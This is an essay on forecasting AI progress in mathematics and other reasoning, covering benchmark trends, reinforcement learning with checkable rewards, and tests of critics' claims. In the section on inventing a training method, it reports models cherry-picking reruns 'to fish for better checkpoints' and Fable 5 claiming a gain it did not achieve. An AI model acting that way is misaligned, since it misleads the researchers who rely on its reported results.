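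"Better algorithms" here includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of data collections and design improvements from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what companies use, and the relative gains from data and design may be different at full scale.

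If Kaplan is right, a shortage of chips would slow progress without necessarily stopping it. Forecasters would also have to rely on something harder to count than chips. Cobbe and colleagues' projection for school word problems shows that an extrapolation can be badly wrong when it assumes the training method will stay the same.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different measure, pretraining loss. Companies first train a model to predict large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and be helpful. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool, but it is measured before this second stage and does not reflect anything the model learns there. The table shows his comparison of four OpenAI models, using figures from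 凤凰网. The capability scores are on Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, language models went from struggling with contest problems to winning olympiad gold. Extending the loss curve in 2025 would have suggested that progress had stopped. A forecaster who looked only at loss would also have ranked GPT-4.5 first and seen almost no difference between the other three models.

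In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. The capability index has not sped up nearly as much, according to 凤凰网's report on METR's analysis. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend in the loss curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text. Even if the bend is real, nobody has a reliable rule for predicting new abilities from a lower loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that no one predicted where on the graph each capability would appear.

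### Where the lines run out

Nothing in the earlier data showed that the loss curve would plateau and then bend. Any extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate, and people need other evidence to judge whether it will. Ho and colleagues write that slower growth in computing could slow the trend, and that AI that helps with AI research could speed it up. According to METR, AI has begun to help with AI research, but growth in computing could still slow.

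Forecasters have also had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list a shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. They add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which leaves little time to collect a long series of scores.

Extending a benchmark's trend is pointless once the benchmark is saturated. Continuing the FrontierMath line from 94% at its earlier slope gives 99.7% in September 2027. That is a prediction about the last one or two problems in a fixed collection, and the models that solve them could be slightly or vastly better than today's. The trend can't be extended from a perfect score at all, because the odds are 1/0 and the log-odds are infinite.

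The puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly scores can go from one end of this range to the other. On the standard setup, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 70.3% in November. The log-odds therefore rose by at least 0.68 a month, more than two and a half times the rate on FrontierMath. Nobody could have projected this trend in March, when there was only a single set of scores close to zero. Assuming FrontierMath's rate would have predicted less than 8% for November.

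Scores also depend on how the test is set up. The same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so a trend line that mixes setups can rise even if the models don't improve. Ho and colleagues had this problem too, because many of the scores they collected from other sources came from tests run in different ways.

Their scale has a related weakness at the top. Few models do well on a new and very hard benchmark, so there is little evidence of how hard it is. They thought their method probably overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. In December 2025 the scale placed the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath's fourth tier, well beyond the best models. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the tier's revised version.

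The choice of tests can also make progress look more general than it is. Benchmarks are meant to compare models, so designers have little reason to publish one on which every model will score zero for ten years. Published benchmarks would therefore mostly show rising scores even if machines were making no progress on some kinds of mathematical work. The fourth tier of FrontierMath is some evidence against this worry. Epoch AI tried to include problems that models would not solve for decades, and models solved nearly all of them, though every problem had an answer that its author already knew.

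No agreed scale connects scores on benchmark problems with the ability to solve open ones. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the best reported result on the benchmark's fourth tier was 23 problems out of 48. No one had established beforehand that a model scoring about half could settle a famous conjecture, or that a model would need a higher score to settle Navier–Stokes. The mass gap problem in Yang–Mills theory was still open in late November, two months after Astra had solved almost all of the benchmark, and extending the trend in scores cannot show when it will be solved.

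## Why has mathematics yielded quickly, and does that carry over to other reasoning?

Judging whether AI will advance as quickly in other kinds of reasoning requires knowing why it advanced so quickly in mathematics, which a trend line doesn't show. The usual explanation is that computers can check mathematical work easily and reliably, which helps both when companies train models and when trained models search for proofs.

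### Learning from checkable rewards

Companies use such checks in reinforcement learning, the method used to train o1. One round of this training in mathematics can go as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. The model gets a problem and writes eight separate solutions.
2. A checker accepts or rejects each one. It may be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the known one, or it may be Lean if the solutions are formal proofs.
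3. Each accepted solution earns a reward of 1 and each rejected one earns 0. If the checker accepts two of the eight, the average reward is 0.25.
4. The training program subtracts this average, which leaves 0.75 for each accepted solution and −0.25 for each rejected one. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the accepted solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The next round starts with a slightly better model. Nobody has to grade anything, so a company can run an enormous number of rounds, and the model can learn from solutions that no person wrote.

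If the checker rejects all eight solutions, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. As *Test-Time Self-Distillation* explains, a pass/fail reward provides a signal only once the model has found a solution. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* calls pass@k. With p at 0.1%, eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of producing anything to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises p to 5%, that chance rises to 34%. This may partly explain why scores on a hard benchmark can stay near zero for a while and then climb steeply.

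A single score per attempt also doesn't show which step went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a remedy called SDPO, which uses the explanations that many checkers give for a failure, such as a program's error message. The model re-evaluates its attempt with the explanation added to its input, and training then pushes it toward the output it would have produced with that explanation.

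The timing of the progress is consistent with checkable rewards having driven it, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the evidence is incomplete, because OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model that produced the unit distance result. Rewarding only correct final answers can also give models bad habits, as Petrov and colleagues found.

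### Ten thousand agents at once

After training, a checker makes a model useful even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. A thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and 10,000 are almost certain to. About ten of those 10,000 would be correct. A person who spent a day reading each attempt would need about two and a half years, on average, to reach the first correct one, while a program can discard the wrong ones without anyone reading them.

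OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run was a search on this scale, with about 10,000 agents in the group that found the proof. According to OpenAI, the agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). If 10,000 agents wrote all of it, each produced on average about as much text as a hundred novels. OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) similarly reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

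The run did more than make 10,000 separate attempts, however. The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI's staff countered this by encouraging groups to try different approaches and by passing useful findings between them.

Lean was also used only after the agents had found their argument, and OpenAI describes no automatic test for the earlier, half-finished ideas. During the search, the models and staff must have relied heavily on judgment about which ideas were promising. An easy final check therefore explains only part of the success.

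### Working horizontally and vertically

Daniel Litt distinguishes between working "horizontally", across a list of problems, and "vertically", on one problem. Horizontal work can make a weak solver look strong. A model with a 1% chance of solving any given problem would solve about ten on a list of a thousand, but would almost certainly fail on a single problem that somebody chose for it. Mathematicians usually can't work horizontally, since each problem may take them months.

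The ten results that OpenAI released in August may fit the horizontal pattern. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, because Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, found no figure for the problems OpenAI had tried and failed to solve. In the interview *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), posted on 1 September, Litt argued that models can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but still struggle with intuition and with identifying the right questions.

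OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes effort the same day. The run started horizontally, with agents working on every open Millennium Prize Problem. It became vertical when staff decided, because of the Euler result, to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and thousands of agents then built on one another's partial results on that one problem.

The Riemann hypothesis fits the horizontal description even less well. Levent Alpöge and Claude spent weeks on that one theorem, so AI no longer succeeds only by sweeping through lists of problems, at least when a mathematician works with it. The horizontal point now holds only as a warning about selection. OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes after seeing where its agents were making progress, and solving a problem chosen that way is easier than solving one that an outsider names in advance.

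### Is mathematics a closed system?

In June 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave a more general reason to expect fast progress. According to LeoDex's *Geoffrey Hinton predicts AI will surpass humans in math within 10 years*, he argued that mathematics is a closed system like chess or Go. A program that has the rules of Go can play any number of games against itself and determine who won, without outside information. Similarly, an AI with a set of axioms could propose conjectures, try to prove them and learn from the results, with no human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, set a precedent by learning Go from the rules alone.

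The comparison with Go holds for proofs, because the rules of logic settle whether a proof is valid. But no rule of logic settles whether a theorem was worth proving, whereas the rules of Go do settle who has won. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give what they call a silly example of how an AI could get lost. Take k true statements and join every pair with "and", then do the same with the new statements, and so on. Every statement this produces is true but useless. Ignoring small factors, the number of statements grows from k to k², k⁴ and k⁸, so ten statements become about 10³² after five steps.

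Barkeshli and colleagues therefore say that a machine that makes discoveries by itself should propose definitions as well as proofs, pick out a few of its results as interesting, and give reasons for the choice. They also want independent criteria for validating the choice, which are much harder to supply than a proof checker. One criterion they suggest is how much a new theorem or concept shortens other proofs. A machine could compute this and learn from it, so Hinton's argument may extend further than skeptics assume. But shortening proofs of dull theorems has little value, and Barkeshli and colleagues also include human evaluation among the tests. People can take decades to find out whether a concept is fruitful, which is far too slow for a training loop.

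Hinton expected AI to surpass people at mathematics within ten years, and the Navier–Stokes proof came about three months later. That is good evidence for his view about finding proofs, but no evidence about whether AI can choose which questions to ask, because people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long before.

### Inventing a training method

If AI has progressed quickly in mathematics because answers are easy to check, it should also do well on other tasks that are easy to check, and worse on tasks where results are slow, expensive or disputed. AI research is a good test of this because it includes both kinds of task.

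Whether a program runs faster is easy to check by timing it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a script for training a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Newer models clearly help with such work, though the work may not require much originality. The AI company Prime Intellect gave several models a research task with a similar feedback loop and found large differences between them, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

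Epoch AI tested originality directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat SDPO, a strong existing self-distillation method that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to do everything from coming up with ideas to analysing the experiments.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it did.

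The task had a numerical score, so the lack of a checker can't be the reason the models failed. But each check required a training run, and the scores varied by chance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and reported the better results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. Keeping the best of many attempts therefore produces false discoveries when the score is noisy, though it works very well with Lean, which rejects a wrong proof however often one submits it.

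Carrying out a known idea through slow experiments was evidently hard, as well as coming up with the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and SDPO seemed to be in both models' training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the original paper.

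The result covers only one invention and two models, so 15% is not a general measure of how close AI is to human researchers. Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work with no agreed score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs from the kind a model can handle. The agent had six days on each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as conference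 reviewers would.

They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. One reviewer called this "proof by example". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

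The agents also had AI reviewers, and the one built into the system never accepted a draft. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as the checker in reinforcement learning, and research might then improve quickly too. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

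A reviewer's reliability matters more as the number of attempts grows. In the earlier example, 10,000 attempts contained ten good ones. A reviewer that wrongly accepted only 1% of the bad ones would let through about 100 of them, so more than nine in ten accepted papers would be bad. Human experts can judge better, but if each paper took two days, one expert would need more than 5,000 years to review a million training attempts.

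Kirgis and colleagues set out the study's limits. It covers two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the first system's software probably didn't cause the failures. Twelve of the coauthors had predicted the results beforehand, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so rejection was no great surprise. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

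### How long such findings last

AI has also improved quickly at games with clear scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little sign in July that models learned from repeated games of Earthborne Rangers. Within months, after GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI reported that frontier models were scoring above the median human on average. This doesn't prove that models learn from practice, but it shows that the July result was not a lasting limit on how well AI plays.

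Office work is harder to grade than mathematics, and AI has improved at it more slowly. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and held them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that the newer models still fell short of that standard.

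These results suggest that fast progress carries over best to tasks with quick and trustworthy checks. They can't show how long other tasks will remain hard for AI. The main models in the two research studies, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, already had stronger successors by the time Epoch AI published its test in October. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models. Which tasks are checkable can also change. Some AI graders badly inflated scores on olympiad proofs in 2025, but a year later GPT-5.4 graded them much as people did. If models become equally good at judging research papers, developers could use them to train other models on work that only experts can grade today.

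## Which current dismissals could later progress refute?

In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he was reporting that the leading models surpassed him on some tasks, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). His first statement was about the systems of the time, and such statements go out of date quickly.

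In late 2026, critics still said that AI's results depend on human direction and vast computing power, that AI only recombines known methods, that the P versus NP problem is out of its reach, that it cannot create concepts or theories, and that a proof nobody understands is not a real success. Later progress is much more likely to refute some of these dismissals than others.

### Human direction and vast computing

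The main critic here is the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman. His essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes proof as the work of as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars of computing. He also says that AI works best when human judgment directs it toward a clearly defined task. This is a fair account of that proof, but the essay appeared in October, just after results that look very different.

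On 6 October, about three weeks before it published its Yang–Mills proof, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single agent, given a single prompt, had produced almost all of the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, or very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents.

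This time the total number of problems posed was also available, a figure Marcus had found missing in May. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or 9.3%. If each failure cost as much as each success, each result cost between about $1,100 and $10,800. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, so each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000.

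OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, however, and a prompt can contain a valuable hint.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. In the second batch of First Proof, the organisers gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems that used models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Experts refereed the answers for correctness and writing quality. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

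For problems of that size, the dismissal is already false. For famous conjectures, only OpenAI has provided evidence that one prompt and a few thousand dollars can be enough. An outsider could settle the matter by naming a long-standing conjecture in advance and publishing a prompt that contains only its statement. If a publicly available model then proved it for under $10,000, almost the only remaining objection would be that a person had chosen the problem.

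### Only recombining known methods

Klainerman writes that AI can search the literature, "combine techniques, and test possible routes to a proof". Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, made a sharper claim in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, posted on Computational Complexity on 4 November 2026. He believes that P versus NP requires "new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own".

The best evidence against this view comes from the October release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than today's methods give is as hard as finding an exact solution. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof since about 2009. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reprints her first reactions. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code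 with a noise test", and that the code was neither of two already known in her field. Such codes spread information over a long string so that a verifier can test it by reading only a few symbols.

A skeptic can reply that the new code is a recursive construction and must have familiar parts. That is probably true, but it is also true of codes that people invent.

Some mathematicians expect their own standard to change. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that people will supply the theories and AI "some of the technical details", and that as AI gets stronger, "we'll redefine what are technical details". The same article quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote in 2014 that if machines took over much of today's research, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation'". Both were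 cheerfully describing a reasonable way for their profession to adapt, but anyone who redefines "technical" as AI improves can't also use the word to measure what machines can do.

Comparing AI proofs with human ones would test the claim that machines only recombine existing techniques while people invent new ones. Specialists could receive a mixture of recent proofs by AI and by people, without names attached, and try to trace every technique to earlier work. If they found untraceable techniques as often in the AI proofs as in the human ones, the claim would be false. Simpler evidence against it would be another researcher using Moshkovitz's "bizarre" code to prove a different theorem.

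### P versus NP

A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer almost no time. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every set of 300. A fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for tens of thousands of others. Most experts believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

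On 3 December, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." He reasons that a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including a neural network with any possible weights. He sees no good approaches, and compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

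Eight days earlier, Aaronson (2026) had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was "not far". AI had just produced two results of the same general type as P ≠ NP, each showing that no method can beat a certain limit.

The determinant and the permanent are two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, too, they differ only in their plus and minus signs. There are quick ways to compute the determinant, but none is known for the permanent. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that circuits restricted to addition and multiplication could not compute the permanent efficiently, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that researchers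 have regarded it as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP ever since. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November.

Anthropic's bound, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), is that the circuit for an n-by-n grid must have size at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. A fixed power n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. It overtakes higher powers very slowly. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, it equals n³ when n is 2²⁷, about 134 million, and n⁴ only when n is 2⁶⁴.

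The other result is about multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The standard method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had spent more than fifty years lowering the exponent. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving that the exponent must exceed 2 to be "all that much easier than P ≠ NP".

These results make it harder to believe that there is "too much to do on the way", as Fortnow put it, because AI did two of those things within two days. A large gap remains, because VP ≠ VNP rules out only circuits that add and multiply, while P ≠ NP has to rule out anything a program can do with the bits of its input. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year, at least for now, and restated his forecast unchanged nine days later.

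Fortnow's record as a forecaster gives some reason for doubt. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in and verifying the details of one of his papers. He now admits that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves in less than five years. A commenter on Computational Complexity adds that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people could not settle the question in centuries. This argument is good if machine research is equivalent to extra centuries of human research. But the October release gives some reason to doubt that, because the model failed on more than nine in ten of the problems, and Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of its results brought P versus NP any closer.

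A verified proof, in either direction, would refute Fortnow's forecast if it came during his lifetime. If an AI settled the question without human direction, that would also refute his narrower claim about new techniques, because either the proof needed none or the AI had found them. Neither man gave a date or a probability, though, and someone could still defend "not far" after decades without a proof. If each stated a probability for a proof by the end of 2030, readers could later compare their forecasts.

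### Concepts, theories and questions

Klainerman's main argument is that finding proofs, which he grants AI can do, does not establish a capacity "to invent new concepts and theories". He asks what score a training program could have used to discover calculus or evolution, and "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" He argues that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to them. In his view, even if machines one day did all the proving, people would still decide which questions matter and develop the concepts that make the answers illuminating.

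The narrower claim, that AI had not yet built a new theory, was fair in October 2026. None of that year's famous proofs clearly contained one. Klainerman's prediction that theory-building will remain human work needs more support than he gives it. His point about finished texts is weaker than it looks because some systems also learn from feedback on their own attempts, as he says in a note. His question about gradients applies equally to natural selection, which never rewarded anyone for discovering general relativity but still produced brains that discovered it. Klainerman can resist this reply because he doubts that the mind reduces to the brain. Readers who don't share that doubt have much less reason to think that machines will never build theories.

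He was attacking Jacob Tsimerman, another 2026 Fields medallist, who has worded his prediction in several ways. Tsimerman said, "I think AI will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years," in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published on 23 July. The next day he told Understanding AI that he was "quite confident" that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

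Klainerman relied on a third version, from Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*. They report that Tsimerman ended his Fields Medal lecture by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. This is their paraphrase, but no other version explicitly covers concepts. Only the Quanta Magazine version includes a deadline.

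Reports also conflict about his new employer. Freiberger and Thomas name Google DeepMind, but Understanding AI, whose reporter interviewed him the day after he announced the move, says he was joining OpenAI's safety team. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* and the notes to his interview on the podcast TOE also name OpenAI, so DeepMind appears to be a mistake. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he is on leave from the University of Toronto and is also scientific director of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

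OpenAI benefits when people expect a lot from its models, so Tsimerman's job there is a reason for some caution about the prediction. But he has also acted on it to his own disadvantage. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears they would train for a career that may not exist.

Tsimerman gave the moving-goalpost argument when Understanding AI asked him whether theory-building would remain beyond AI. He said people had claimed that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest mathematics but never research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI was more cautious in the same article. He said the evidence so far did not show whether models would stop improving before they could produce truly new theories.

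Tsimerman's own career is a small point in his favour, because it shows that problem solving can lead to theory building, at least in people. In 2018 he and two colleagues proved a conjecture in geometry and in the process developed a framework, called o-minimal GAGA, that they and others could reuse. Peter Sarnak, his former adviser, calls him both a problem solver and a theory builder.

### A test for theory-building

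"AI cannot create theories" is hard to refute until someone says what would count as a theory. Klainerman contrasts Niels Henrik Abel's proof with Évariste Galois's framework. Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Galois then attached to each equation a group, which records the symmetries of its solutions, and showed that the group determines whether such a formula exists. Klainerman says that Abel's original proof is essentially forgotten, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

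The contrast suggests four conditions for a new theory.

1. It contains a concept that does not already exist in the literature under another name.
2. At least two known theorems that had seemed unrelated follow from it more simply than before.
3. It raises a question that nobody had asked, and answers at least part of it.
4. People who had no part in creating it use it to prove something they could not prove otherwise.

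Galois theory meets all the conditions. It explains, for example, both Abel's theorem and why Gauss could construct a regular 17-sided polygon with ruler and compass. The made-up "Goedecke set", which contains the numbers whose digits add up to a prime, might meet the first condition but would fail the second.

Sarnak has proposed a related experiment, which he calls the AlphaZero Test. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on the new geometry that Alexander Grothendieck had built, so a machine might have to invent something comparable. But it might instead find a long calculation that needs no theory, and then its success would not show that it can build theories. Judging a machine's theories directly avoids this problem.

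The following example uses invented numbers. It tests the claim that no AI will produce a new theory, in the sense above, by 23 July 2028, two years after Quanta Magazine published Tsimerman's prediction.

The organisers pick one field, such as number theory, and write ten short briefs. Each describes some known results and puzzling examples but names no problem to solve, because choosing the question is part of the task. An AI system works on each brief without human help and submits one theory of at most 40 pages. Ten mathematicians get the same briefs and have a year to work on them. The limit of one submission per brief stops a company from entering thousands of theories and advertising the best.

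Klainerman and Tsimerman each nominate three specialists to the panel, none of whom works for an AI company. A theory needs four of the six votes, so at least one nominee from each side must vote for it. Three nominees voting together could still block a theory, which is one reason to hide who wrote it.

To blind the judges, an editor rewrites all 20 papers in the same style, and the judges don't know how many are by AI. After voting, each judge guesses whether a human or an AI wrote each paper. A judge who guessed by tossing a coin would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so one who does that well can probably recognise the AI papers despite the editing, and the organisers should replace that judge.

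The judges vote on the first three conditions in the second half of 2028. The organisers then publish the theories that passed but keep the authors' names sealed until July 2030, to see whether anyone uses the theories. The human authors would have to wait two years for credit, so the organisers would need to pay them well.

One AI theory that met all four conditions would refute the claim that AI cannot create theories. Confirming Tsimerman's prediction would take more evidence, because he said that AI would be better than mathematicians. If ten AI papers were compared with ten by mathematicians, a lead of one or two would be weak evidence of that.

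A failure would be harder to interpret. If the human theories failed as well, the test was too hard. If only the AI theories failed, Tsimerman's deadline would look wrong, but a system from 2032 might still succeed. Two years is also a short time for a theory to prove useful. Tsimerman and his colleagues used methods from Hodge theory, the field of their 2018 framework, to prove a major new theorem six years later. The test would therefore miss some good theories, both human and AI.

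### A proof that nobody understands

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should want more from a proof than correctness. For most of history, they write, a person could not prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then share those ideas and, at least in principle, check the proof themselves, so nobody had to take the theorem on trust. They concede that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians widely treat formal proofs as the gold standard. But they think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

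On the day of the Riemann announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics added the objection that nobody could reasonably claim responsibility for the document, and that producing proofs in this way seemed designed to excuse people from responsibility for scientific work. It also said the value of the Riemann hypothesis lay in how it had guided the development of large areas of mathematics.

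Whether the Riemann code is a "proof" depends partly on the definition. It meets Hilbert's definition, and more literally than almost any proof in a journal. Nesterov points out that people already accept programs that nobody understands, such as the neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess. No experiment can settle whether mathematicians should also accept proofs that nobody understands.

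This claim often comes with one about ability, that AI cannot explain its proofs. Later progress could refute that, and may already be doing so. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that, on the night of the October release, Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. But when she asked GPT-6 Astra to state two key properties of one construction, the model assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. She then spent weeks studying the proof with Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. By the end of the month she had given two whiteboard talks on the proof.

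The talks matter because Tao had proposed in August that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", even after formal verification. He can't have invented this standard to belittle the Riemann proof, because he set it three months earlier and it applies to human authors too. The Unique Games proof seems to have come close to meeting his standard within a month, although the explanation came from specialists who worked very hard for it, not from the model that wrote the proof.

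Tao expects AI to get considerably better at exposition, but warns that a text can be too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, the writing usually shows it, through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows where to slow down. An AI may remove these signs and leave a proof that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

A test of explanation should therefore examine the readers. One group of specialists could study an AI's explanation of an AI proof, while a similar group studied a person's explanation of a comparable human proof. A month later, without AI help, both groups would give talks and answer questions about which steps are essential and which would fail if an assumption changed. If the first group did as well as the second, the claim that AI cannot explain its proofs would be false.

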